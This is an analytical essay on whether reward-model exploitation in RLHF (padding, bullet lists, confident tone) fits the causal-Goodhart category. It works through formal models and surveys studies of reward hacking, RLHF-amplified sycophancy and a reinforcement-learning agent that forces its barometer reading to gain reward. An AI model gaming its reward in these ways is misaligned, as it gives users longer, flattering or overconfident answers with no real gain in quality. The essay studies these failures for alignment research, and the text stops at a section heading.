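# Do reward models fail by causal Goodhart? Length, list formatting and confident tone

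## Reward models and the surface features that policies exploit

A reward model is a neural network that gives a response to a question a single numerical score. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can choose between two answers. They collect many of these choices, fit a reward model to them, and adjust a language model until its responses score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the choices now often come from other AI systems.

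The policy is the language model being adjusted, and the reference policy is the same model before adjustment. The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for quality, which is what the developers want. Quality can't be measured directly, so researchers have to choose a substitute, such as the votes of human readers or the correctness of a final answer, and their results depend a good deal on which one they choose.

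Policies trained against a reward model often produce longer responses with more bullet points and a more confident tone, without a matching improvement in quality. Length, list formatting and expressed confidence are surface features, meaning properties that one can measure without judging whether the response is good. Some are trivial to compute. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures length by counting characters.

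### From pairs of answers to a score

Suppose someone asks whether to keep bread in the refrigerator. A plain answer might run:

No. Bread goes stale because its starch recrystallises, which happens fastest at refrigerator temperature. It's better to keep the loaf at room temperature for a few days, or to freeze it.

Here is the same answer, padded:

> An important reason bread goes stale is that its starch recrystallises. This happens fastest at refrigerator temperature, so the refrigerator is generally a poor place to keep it. You can keep the loaf at room temperature for a few days or freeze it.

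And here it is as a confident bulleted list:

> **Absolutely not.**
> - **Why:** the starch recrystallises, without question fastest at refrigerator temperature, and the bread goes stale.
> - **For a few days:** room temperature.
> - **Otherwise:** the freezer, every time.

All three answers give the same advice for the same reason. The bulleted answer differs from the plain one in both layout and tone, so if it scored higher, we could not tell from the score alone whether the layout or the tone was responsible.

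Suppose a labeller compares a plain answer with a bulleted one and chooses the bulleted one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response are stored as a preference pair, which in its basic form doesn't include the reason for the choice.

To turn pairs into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability p1/(p1 + p2). If one writes each strength as e to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

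P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe for training a reward model. Developers take a language model, attach a small linear layer that outputs one number, and train the result to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs of responses. Here r is the score, and σ converts the difference in scores into the probability that the chosen response is preferred. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong.

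Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every response to a given prompt changes nothing. More broadly, many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out. A feature that merely accompanies quality can be indistinguishable, in the data, from one that matters. The loss contains no term for why the labeller chose as they did. If chosen responses tend to be longer, a reward model that gives points for length will often predict the choices better, whether or not length influenced them.

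### Three ways to optimise a reward

In an invented example, a reward model gives the plain answer 1.0, the padded answer 1.5 and the bulleted answer 2.1. These scores are enough to show what each optimisation method does with them.

In the simplest method, best-of-n, a developer draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the top one. If the three bread answers are the sample, the user gets the bulleted list. The method doesn't change the policy's weights, so it can only pick among responses that the policy already produces.

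Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to estimate the expected score, reinforces responses that beat the estimate, and limits how far each update can shift the probabilities. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the second network's estimate with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. In the bread example the average is about 1.53. The bulleted answer scores 0.57 above it and the plain answer 0.53 below, so the update makes bulleted lists more likely and plain prose less likely. The padded answer scores almost exactly the average, so its probability hardly changes. All the answers contain the same facts, so the policy learns only about form from this group.

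Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from ordinary language, and developers therefore usually add a KL penalty. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to a response and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zero means that the two policies are identical. Training then maximises

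average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution. The best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

The exponential can make the policy consistently favor a feature that the reward model only modestly prefers. The bulleted answer scores 1.1 points higher than the plain one. If the reference policy was equally likely to write either, then at β = 0.5 the optimal policy writes the bulleted answer about nine times as often. At β = 0.1 the ratio is roughly 60,000 to one. Actual training runs stop well short of the optimum, but they move the policy toward it.

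According to Lambert, the KL penalty is still the most common restraint in RLHF as of 2026. Many developers have switched it off when training models to reason on problems with automatically checkable answers, where the reward is harder to exploit. Lambert also notes that PPO typically moves a policy much further from its reference in KL divergence than best-of-n does.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the exact solution above and runs it backwards: if a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the policy directly, using the same preference pairs:

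−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

Training raises the probability of chosen responses, relative to the reference policy, and lowers that of rejected ones. The reward is now implicit in the log-ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. It can still pick up a bias toward bullet points from the preference pairs, just as an explicit reward model can.

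### When the score rises and quality does not

A policy exploits a surface feature when it raises its score by producing more of that feature without improving quality. In the bread example, a policy that switches from plain answers to bulleted ones gains 1.1 points but gives the user no new information.

Lambert gives verbose, confident-sounding responses as a standard example of over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then falls. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning reward even on new prompts, but a higher reward no longer means a better response.

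Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Lists to Emojis* that policies exploit format because it is easier to change than content is to improve. A policy that already writes grammatical English can add bold type to any answer, but may be unable to answer a hard question correctly. If the reward model gives higher scores for both, optimisation will tend to add formatting before it improves content.

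Not every long or formatted answer is exploitation, though. Lambert compares how two versions of the same model, one trained only to follow instructions and one trained further with DPO, respond to a request to explain RLHF. The first writes four paragraphs of prose, while the second gives similar information at greater length, in numbered points under bold headings. Lambert does not regard this as a defect in itself, since many users like fuller answers and the style of an explanation is part of its worth. Someone in a hurry may well prefer the bulleted bread answer, and for that reader it is the better one. Whether an answer counts as exploitation therefore depends on how quality is measured, and two people with different measures can disagree about the same pair of answers.

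Current reward models still do badly when style conflicts with human preference. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on such conflicts, using pairs of answers from Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. One model agreed with the voters 51 percent of the time and the other four between 20 and 36 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Because the test uses only pairs with a conflict, it is weak evidence of how often these models err on ordinary pairs, but scores that far below chance mean that something other than the voters' judgement was driving the ranking. The direction of the error also varies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found length, overconfidence and sycophancy biases in reward models that are strong overall, some of which now penalise length.

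Widely used products show the same drift, sometimes in features nobody had thought to monitor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began mentioning goblins more often. Use of the word rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Two thirds of the mentions were in responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, though these made up only 2.5 percent of all responses. OpenAI audited the training data and found that, in 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage this personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to responses where the personality was switched off.

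### Observing a feature and setting it

OpenAI's audit compared answers that happened to mention goblins with answers that didn't, so it cannot show whether the mentions themselves raised the score. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. In that case, goblins would have been correlated with high scores without contributing to them.

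Causal graphs are one way to distinguish them. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that changing A, with everything else left alone, would change B. For example, informative answers tend to be longer, because they have more to say, and they also tend to be better. So one arrow runs from informativeness to length and another from informativeness to quality. Suppose for now that no arrow runs from length to quality. Length and quality will still be correlated, because informativeness causes both.

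Length and quality can be strongly associated across all answers even when they are unrelated among informative answers and among uninformative ones. In a hypothetical set of answers with no such relation within either group, half are informative. Of the informative answers, 80 percent are long and 90 percent are good. Of the uninformative answers, 20 percent are long and 30 percent are good. Overall, 78 percent of the long answers are good, compared with 42 percent of the short ones.

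Suppose an editor now lengthens all the short answers without adding information. Every answer is then long, and 60 percent of them are good, the same share as in the whole collection before the edit. The share would also be 60 percent if the editor had instead shortened all the long answers without losing information.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(good | L = long) is the probability that an answer is good given that we observe it to be long, here 78 percent, while P(good | do(L = long)) is the probability given that someone has set it to be long, here 60 percent. On the graph, do(L) means erasing every arrow that points into L, because the editor, rather than informativeness, now determines length. Arrows out of L stay. If extra words themselves improved answers, there would be an arrow from length to quality, and do(L) would reveal its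 effect.

The distinction between observing a feature and setting it also applies to the reward model's score, where it is easy to demonstrate. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to read pairs of responses and propose which differences explained why a reward model had scored one above the other. To test each proposal, they added the supposed cause to the lower-scoring response, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and had the reward model score both again. Across three reward models, these edits moved the score as predicted in both directions for only 35 to 38 percent of the proposals, though clumsy rewriting may explain some of the failures.

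A surface feature can affect a response's score, its quality, or both. If adding bullet points raises the score without improving quality, a policy can exploit them. One possible explanation is causal Goodhart, in which a proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy directly fails to raise the goal. Another is that labellers like lists, in which case the reward model has learned their taste correctly and the mistake is treating that taste as a measure of quality. The reward model may also give wrong scores to responses unlike any in its training data. A chart of a training run can't distinguish these explanations, because in each case the reward climbs while quality stays flat.

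## What causal Goodhart is, and the four premises of the causal account

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law as the warning that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The warning fits reward models well enough, but it explains little by itself because a measure can stop working for several different reasons.

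Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. He calls the goal V and the proxy U. In causal Goodhart, U and V are correlated because V causes U, or because some third thing causes both. Raising U by a route that doesn't involve V then leaves V unchanged.

His example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players tend to be tall, and takes up basketball. Height helps people play well, but practice improves their play without affecting their height.

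Garrabrant also gives a test for telling causal Goodhart from the other three kinds. Causal Goodhart disappears if one only samples cases where the proxy is already high, instead of making it high. For example, the best basketball players in a gym will be taller than average, so basketball skill works as a proxy for finding tall people.

### Two ways to get a long response

A small model shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose each response has informativeness I, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its length is L = I + e, where e is independent of I, has the same distribution, and covers everything else that affects length, such as a wordy style. Quality is Q = I, so informativeness is again the common cause of length and quality, and length has no effect on quality.

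Now suppose labellers compare random pairs of these responses and always choose the better one. They will choose the longer one 75 percent of the time, even if they ignore length. A reward model whose only input is length should estimate quality as L/2, because half of the variance in length comes from informativeness and half from e. Let L/2 be the proxy reward.

A developer searches a large collection for responses with L = 2. Their mean quality is 1, which is exactly what the proxy reward predicts. A second developer takes responses at random and pads each one until L = 2, trimming the few that start out longer. The proxy reward is again 1, but the mean quality is 0, because the editing didn't touch informativeness. In Pearl's notation,

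E[Q | L = 2] = 1, while E[Q | do(L = 2)] = 0,

where E stands for the mean.

Real reward models take the whole response as input, so they wouldn't need to use length if they could measure informativeness perfectly. But suppose a reward model measures informativeness with an error as large as e, and call this measurement C. Its best estimate of quality is then (L + C)/3. Each unit of padding now raises the score by a third of a point instead of half a point, and still adds nothing to quality.

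*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of the content and the length of the response, while human preference depends only on the content. A reward model fitted to length and a noisy measure of the content gave length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect was zero by construction. So a common cause and a noisy measure of content are enough to make a reward model reward padding. A simulation cannot show whether real preference data has this structure.

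### Which variable does the optimiser set?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides causal Goodhart into three cases, according to which variable the optimiser intervenes on.

The optimiser may set the shared cause of the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking generally. Scores on two tests were correlated partly because some pupils were better at taking tests, and the training weakens that correlation. In the length model, this would mean making every response very informative, for example by setting I = 2. Average length and average quality both rise to 2, but length no longer helps anyone tell good responses from bad ones, because all the remaining variation in length comes from e. Length has therefore failed as a measure of quality, which is a problem for anyone who goes on optimising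 with it, even though every response is now excellent. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the outcome needn't be worse than before.

In the intermediary case, the optimiser sets a variable that lies on the causal path from the goal to the proxy. Suppose the goal is thoroughness, the proxy is length, and thorough answers are longer because they need more paragraphs. A policy that writes eight paragraphs for every question will produce long answers that are no more thorough than before.

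Metric manipulation is the most direct case, in which the optimiser sets the proxy itself, like a teacher who changes the grades. Padding is metric manipulation if length is the proxy. If the proxy is the reward model's score, padding fits the intermediary case better, since informativeness affects length and length affects the score. The choice matters little, because padding raises the score without improving quality under either description.

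Manheim and Garrabrant also list several situations that look like causal Goodhart but are not. One is selecting on a proxy while ignoring a shared cause. A developer might firmly believe that extra words improve answers. This is false in the length model, but the belief does no harm as long as the developer only picks long responses from those that arise anyway, because the responses with L = 2 have a mean quality of 1 whatever the developer believes. Manheim (2018) makes the same point in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, arguing that a mistaken causal picture can by itself lead to regressional or extremal Goodhart, but that causal Goodhart requires an action that changes the causal structure.

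However, Manheim and Garrabrant note that the proxy and the goal are uncorrelated for any fixed value of the shared cause. If every available response has I = 0, choosing the longest one selects only for e, and quality stays at 0, just as it would after padding. The three bread answers are like this, since none is more informative than the others. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this resembles extremal Goodhart, because the selection happens under different conditions from those in which the correlation arose. Garrabrant's test therefore needs the qualification that sampling cases with a high proxy value avoids the failure only if the cases differ in the shared cause.

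### A conflicting use of the term

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply causal Goodhart to the length of chatbots' answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which measures how far one can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. In a short passage on Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart, they suppose that informativeness makes answers both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to use length, and selecting for a high score will yield longer answers that are no better. They call this causal Goodhart and describe it as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. In a footnote, they explain that random noise is correlated with the sum of signal and noise but has no causal relation to the signal. Noise is therefore one example of a feature that accompanies a high score without producing what the score is meant to measure.

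This conflicts with the earlier definition. The length model has the common cause they describe, yet selecting its responses with L = 2 gives a mean quality of 1, not 0. The model has the same form as the example of regressional Goodhart in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. When the true reward and the noise have mean zero and equal variance, Gao and colleagues' formula for that example gives an expected true reward of half the proxy, the same L/2 as above. If they mean "select" literally, what they call causal Goodhart is the ignored shared cause that Manheim and Garrabrant explicitly excluded.

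Gao and colleagues may not have meant selection literally. Even Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce causal Goodhart as a case where selecting for a proxy breaks its connection to the goal, then define it in the next sentence in terms of intervening. Their example, carrying an umbrella to make it rain, is an intervention rather than selection. Gao and colleagues are right that the longer answers will be no better if the policy learns to pad, or if all the candidate answers are equally informative. But their passage doesn't specify how the answers become longer, and the conclusion depends on that.

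The difference also affects what we should expect to see. Gao and colleagues think causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, but the two look different in the length model. Among responses that arise anyway, each extra unit of length comes with half a point of quality on average, while each unit of padding comes with none.

In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) define causal Goodhart as intervening on a variable that affects the proxy without involving the goal. A policy that pads its answers fits this definition well. But they reserve the category for tampering, as when an agent that should deliver diamonds rewrites its reward function to reward rocks, and they class badly designed proxies as regressional or extremal. Padding doesn't change the reward model, so under their classification it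 isn't causal Goodhart. The definition seems the better guide here, because it describes the mechanism and doesn't depend on where in the system the flaw is.

At the other extreme, Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram. That may be a good way to organise the subject, but it would make the causal explanation of long answers true almost automatically. Under the narrower meaning, which requires an intervention that raises the proxy, the explanation can be false.

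### How length fails in the other three kinds

Regressional Goodhart happens when one selects on an imperfect measure. In a response with L = 2, on average half of the extra length comes from informativeness and half from e. Someone who used length as the estimate of quality would expect 2 and get 1 on average. Longer responses are still better on average, and Garrabrant calls this kind by far the most benign because choosing the highest proxy value remains the right thing to do. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that it shouldn't count as Goodhart's law at all, because the proxy is no worse a measure at high values than it was before. This seems correct for the proxy reward L/2, which estimates quality correctly on average at every length as long as one only selects.

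In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. Suppose labellers compared only answers of 50 to 500 words, and the longer ones were better. A reward model might extend the pattern and give its highest scores to answers of 3,000 words, which few people would finish. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example, and mention having seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. In causal Goodhart, by contrast, padding can fail even at ordinary lengths. In the length model, about 8 percent of responses are longer than L = 2 without any intervention, so a reward model trained on them would have many examples of that length in its training data.

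Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with a different goal. Suppose a firm sells training answers to a developer, who pays for those that the reward model ranks highest. Once the firm finds out that the reward model favors length, it pads its answers, and length becomes a worse guide to quality. The padding is an ordinary intervention on length, but the case is adversarial because the padding serves the firm's purposes. A policy could also be adversarial if it had aims of its own and manipulated the reward model to achieve them, but we don't need to assume this to explain wordy answers.

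### Can an AI system make this mistake?

Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He thought that most AI systems didn't act in environments where it would be a problem, and that those that did could easily avoid it.

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built an example. A simulated dog wants to go for a walk, without its coat if it will be sunny and with it if it will rain. Air pressure determines the weather. The dog can't observe the pressure, but it can read a barometer and press a button that sets the barometer to "high". Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, ten times each. In all ten runs, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from a store of past experiences, learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat. Advantage actor-critic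 (A2C), which learns only from what its current policy does, waited for a genuine high reading in all ten runs and earned about twice as much reward. Ashton guesses that the DQN's store didn't record whether the dog had pressed the button, so the good walks that followed genuine high readings made the forced ones look good too.

The example shows that an AI system can make the error and that the training method matters, but it doesn't carry over neatly to chatbots. The dog's reward depended on the actual weather, so a dog that pressed the button often got wet and could learn from it. PPO and GRPO resemble A2C in learning from the current policy's own behaviour, but that doesn't show that they are safe. Padding really does raise a reward model's score, so a policy trained on that score has no mistaken belief about its reward to correct. The causal mistake, if there is one, is in the reward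 model's use of length as evidence of quality, and in the developer's decision to optimise a score that depends on length.

### The causal account as an argument

The causal account is the claim that causal Goodhart explains why policies exploit surface features. For any particular feature, it has four premises:

1. The feature goes along with preference in the training data because a common cause, such as informativeness, produces both.
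2. The reward model responds to the feature itself, so that adding the feature and changing nothing else raises the score.
3. The feature does not itself raise quality.
4. Optimisation raises the feature by a route that bypasses the common cause.

If all four premises are true, optimisation will raise the score through this feature without raising quality. The premises are consistent with each other, because the length model with padding satisfies all four, but in practice some could easily be true while others are false. They could also hold for length but not for lists or a confident tone.

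Together, premises 2, 3 and 4 are enough to produce a higher score with no gain in quality. Premise 1 explains how the reward model came to favor the feature. If that premise were false, the failure would still occur but would not be causal Goodhart, so even blatant exploitation of length by a policy can't confirm the whole account.

Recent work often relies on some of the premises without separating them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes length as a factor that influences the predicted reward but not the true one, which amounts to premises 2 and 3. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes wordiness and elaborate formatting to traits that correlate with high scores but have no causal connection to success at the task. Elsewhere it explains the same failures by optimisation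 pushing policies into regions that the reward model's training data hardly covered, which is extremal Goodhart. Both explanations could be true at once, but they call for different evidence. If poor coverage is the problem, training on comparisons of very long answers should help a good deal. Under the causal account, the reward model can go wrong even on lengths it has seen thousands of times.

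The premises can also be partly true. Suppose extra words help slightly, so that quality is I + 0.1L. The best estimate of quality from length is now 0.6L, so responses padded to L = 2 get a proxy reward of 1.2, but their mean quality is 0.2. One sixth of the predicted improvement is real, and the causal account explains the rest.

### What gains if a premise fails

If no common cause links the feature to preference in the data, a reward model that still favors the feature must have got this bias elsewhere, perhaps from the language model it was built on or from the habits of an AI labeller. A policy would exploit the bias in the same way, but the remedy would be different. Collecting pairs of equally informative answers removes a correlation due to informativeness but doesn't affect a bias with another origin.

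Premise 2 is the one most exposed to bad measurement. Long responses may get high scores because they contain more, in which case the reward model is responding to content rather than length. Researchers can check this with a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. The plain and padded bread answers are roughly such a pair. Someone who lengthens an answer may also add an example or blur a sentence, and the change in score then reflects the whole edit. If careful pairs show no effect of length, the growth in length during training needs another explanation, such as policies becoming more informative.

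Counterfactual pairs can also test premise 3 if we show them to readers instead of a reward model. The rival explanation is that people like lists because they are easier to scan. If so, a policy that writes more lists is giving people what they want, and there may be no failure to explain.

Labellers may also choose a confident answer because it sounds right, when it is in fact wrong. Which premise this challenges depends on how quality is defined. If quality means the labellers' votes, a confident tone raises quality and premise 3 is false. If quality means correctness, premise 3 can still hold, but premise 1 is doubtful, because the tone itself won the votes and no common cause was needed. Either way, the reward model has predicted the labellers accurately. The fault is in the labels, so predicting them better would not help.

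If premise 4 is false, optimisation only selects among responses whose length still reflects their informativeness. Longer responses will then tend to be better, and any shortfall in quality is regressional Goodhart, or extremal Goodhart if the selection is strong enough to leave the range of the training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives some support for this. It found that optimising against a reward model behaves much like using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws, though it did not test reinforcement learning.

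## Whether an optimised policy intervenes on a feature or only selects for it

Premise 4 of the causal account requires optimisation to raise a feature by a route that bypasses the common cause. For length, this means that the policy learns to pad. One can object that the standard methods, at least in their ideal form, only make some of the reference policy's answers more common and others rarer. If the average answer gets longer, that is because long answers scored well, not because the policy learned to pad. By Garrabrant's test this is selection, so causal Goodhart would be the wrong diagnosis even if the longer answers were no better.

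### Why the exact optimum only selects

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore still has zero probability under the optimal policy.

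Now take all the responses to one prompt that have the same score, say 1.5. The factor exp(r/β) is identical for all of them, so it cancels when we compare them with each other. If one was three times as probable as another under the reference policy, it still is. The mix of responses at that score therefore stays the same, and so does their mean quality:

E_π[Q | x, r] = E_ref[Q | x, r].

Optimisation changes how often the policy produces responses with a given score, but not the average quality of those responses.

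Best-of-n has the same property. If ties are rare enough to ignore, it multiplies a response's probability by n × U^(n−1), where U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. U depends only on the score, so this factor cancels too.

The result holds for each prompt separately but can fail when we pool prompts, because optimisation affects some prompts more than others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give an example with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. Exact reweighting leaves the share of wrong answers among accepted answers unchanged on every prompt, yet in their setting the pooled share rises by 5.7 percentage points. Someone reading a chart that averages over prompts could therefore think the policy had learned something new when it had only selected among answers it could already give.

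### The same length at two prices

In the length model, length is informativeness plus an independent remainder (L = I + e), quality is I, and the proxy reward is L/2. With β = 0.5, the exact optimum multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(L), which is exp(I) × exp(e). Multiplying a normal density with mean 0 and variance 1 by exp(z) moves its mean to 1 and leaves its variance unchanged, so the means of I and e both rise from 0 to 1. The optimised policy therefore has a mean length of 2 and a mean quality of 1, which matches its mean proxy reward.

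The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means. Each of the two shifts adds half a nat, so the total is 1 nat.

If the policy instead pads every answer by two units, it reaches the same mean length and proxy reward with no gain in quality. The whole shift is now in e, which gives a KL divergence of 2²/2 = 2 nats from the reference policy. After the KL penalty, the reweighted policy gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the padded one gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the reference policy. If the KL penalty worked perfectly, a policy that could become more informative would not benefit from padding this much.

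Best-of-n sampling behaves similarly. The best of six responses has a mean length of about 1.8 and a mean quality of about 0.9, with a KL divergence of 0.96 nats from the base policy.

The two policies also differ at any fixed length. The reweighted policy's answers with L = 2 have a mean quality of 1, the same as under the reference policy. The padded policy's answers with L = 2 have a mean quality of 0, and at every other length its mean quality is also one unit below the reference policy's.

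### When one prompt's answers are equally informative

A policy's answers to a prompt may not vary much in informativeness, although we have assumed so far that they do. Asked about bread ten times, the same policy may give the same two facts each time, in more or fewer words. If informativeness doesn't vary at all within a prompt, we can set it to 0, so that L = e. The reward model still scores L/2, because it learned from other data.

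Reweighting with β = 0.5 now moves only e. Mean length rises to 1, the proxy reward rises to 0.5, and quality stays at 0. Every answer the policy gives is one that the reference policy could have given, so the policy hasn't padded anything. It has become more likely to give the wordier of several equally informative answers, which a user would find hard to tell apart from padding.

In cases between these extremes, informativeness has some variance v within a prompt, and reweighting raises its mean by v and the mean of e by 1. With v = 1/4, the proxy reward predicts a gain of 0.625, but the real gain is 0.25.

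| Change to the policy | Mean length | Proxy reward | Mean quality | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, v = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reweighting, v = 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Reweighting, v = 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Padding by two units | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The reward model could have learned to favor length even though both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, because the answers may come from different models, one of which can provide more information. Length can then correlate with informativeness across the training pairs and still be unrelated to it among one policy's answers to one prompt. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues point out that a reward model's measured reliance on a feature depends on the responses used to measure it.

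The objection to premise 4 is therefore correct about the exact optimum, but it should not reassure developers much, because selection alone can produce longer answers that are no better. The objection does change the diagnosis from causal Goodhart to the case that Manheim and Garrabrant liken to extremal Goodhart.

### Which traits optimisation amplifies

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for when reweighting makes a trait more common. Let g be any bounded measure of the trait in a response. For a given prompt,

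E_π[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / E_ref[exp(r/β)].

The trait becomes more common if and only if it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the reference policy's answers. For best-of-n, the change is n × Cov_ref(g, U^(n−1)), so the same condition applies with U^(n−1) in place of exp(r/β).

The condition doesn't require the reward model to respond to the trait itself. An ideal reward model that scored only informativeness would still make answers longer in the length model, because length and informativeness are correlated. So a rise in length during training is not by itself evidence of failure, and one also has to apply the formula to quality. The formula still works in the length model, although length has no upper limit. It gives a rise of 2 in length and 1 in quality when v = 1, and a rise of 1 in length and none in quality when v = 0.

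When the KL penalty is strong, optimisation changes the average of a feature g by roughly Cov_ref(g, r)/β. If g is a trait that a response either has or lacks, the trait becomes more common when responses with it have the higher mean score. When the penalty is weak, the highest-scoring responses dominate, and the direction can flip. Suppose half of a policy's answers are plain and all score 0. The other half are lists, of which 90 percent score −1 and 10 percent score 3. At β = 10 the share of lists falls slightly, to 49 percent, but at β = 1 it rises to 70 percent, even though lists score worse on average.

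Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they produced 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean score. As n grew, best-of-n chose agreement more often on those prompts and less often on the others. This is good evidence that the formula describes best-of-n in practice, where the weights are exact. For reinforcement learning, the result depends on training reaching the exact optimum, an assumption they list as a limitation.

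### How real training departs from the optimum

Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the problem of approximating it. The argument that optimisation only selects for a feature applies to the target distribution. Training takes a limited number of small steps on a network's weights, and it can produce a different distribution.

One departure from exact reweighting occurs even if each prompt has its own parameters. Li and colleagues show that under ordinary gradient training, the more common of two equally rewarded responses gains on the other, whereas exact reweighting would preserve their odds. If a wordy answer and an informative one have the same score and the policy already writes the wordy one more often, training widens the gap and mean quality at that score falls. It would rise if the informative answer were more common at the start.

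Shared parameters matter more for padding than for particular facts. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes it wordier about bread can also make it wordier about tax law. An opening sentence that restates the question fits nearly any prompt, while facts about starch are useful on very few. If the reward model rewards length on every prompt, the updates that encourage padding reinforce each other, while those that encourage particular facts mostly don't.

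Li and colleagues studied this effect in a setting small enough to compute every probability. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, an automatic checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before training, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong, and the exact optimum would have left that share unchanged. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced the share to 2.5 percent. When all the problems had the same wrong answer, it ended at 16 percent on average, with wide variation between runs. At three times the learning rate, the shared error gained 60 percentage points. When each problem had a separate copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many problems shared the error.

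This happens because every problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely across the network, and every problem that rejects it makes it less likely. A length bias resembles the shared error, since padding raises the reward on most prompts. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the network had about 100,000 parameters, the researchers planted the errors beforehand, and whether an error grew or shrank depended partly on the learning rate. A strong KL penalty brought training back toward exact reweighting, but this also removed the useful suppression of rare errors.

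Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found similar evidence in an actual language model, though a small one. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, they trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on its answers.

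Exact reweighting on the test prompts would have made the wrong answers rarer, because they get no reward. Instead, the model learned a behaviour that increased reward on average and carried it over to prompts where it didn't. If padding generalises in the same way, premise 4 is more accurate for real training than for the optimum.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

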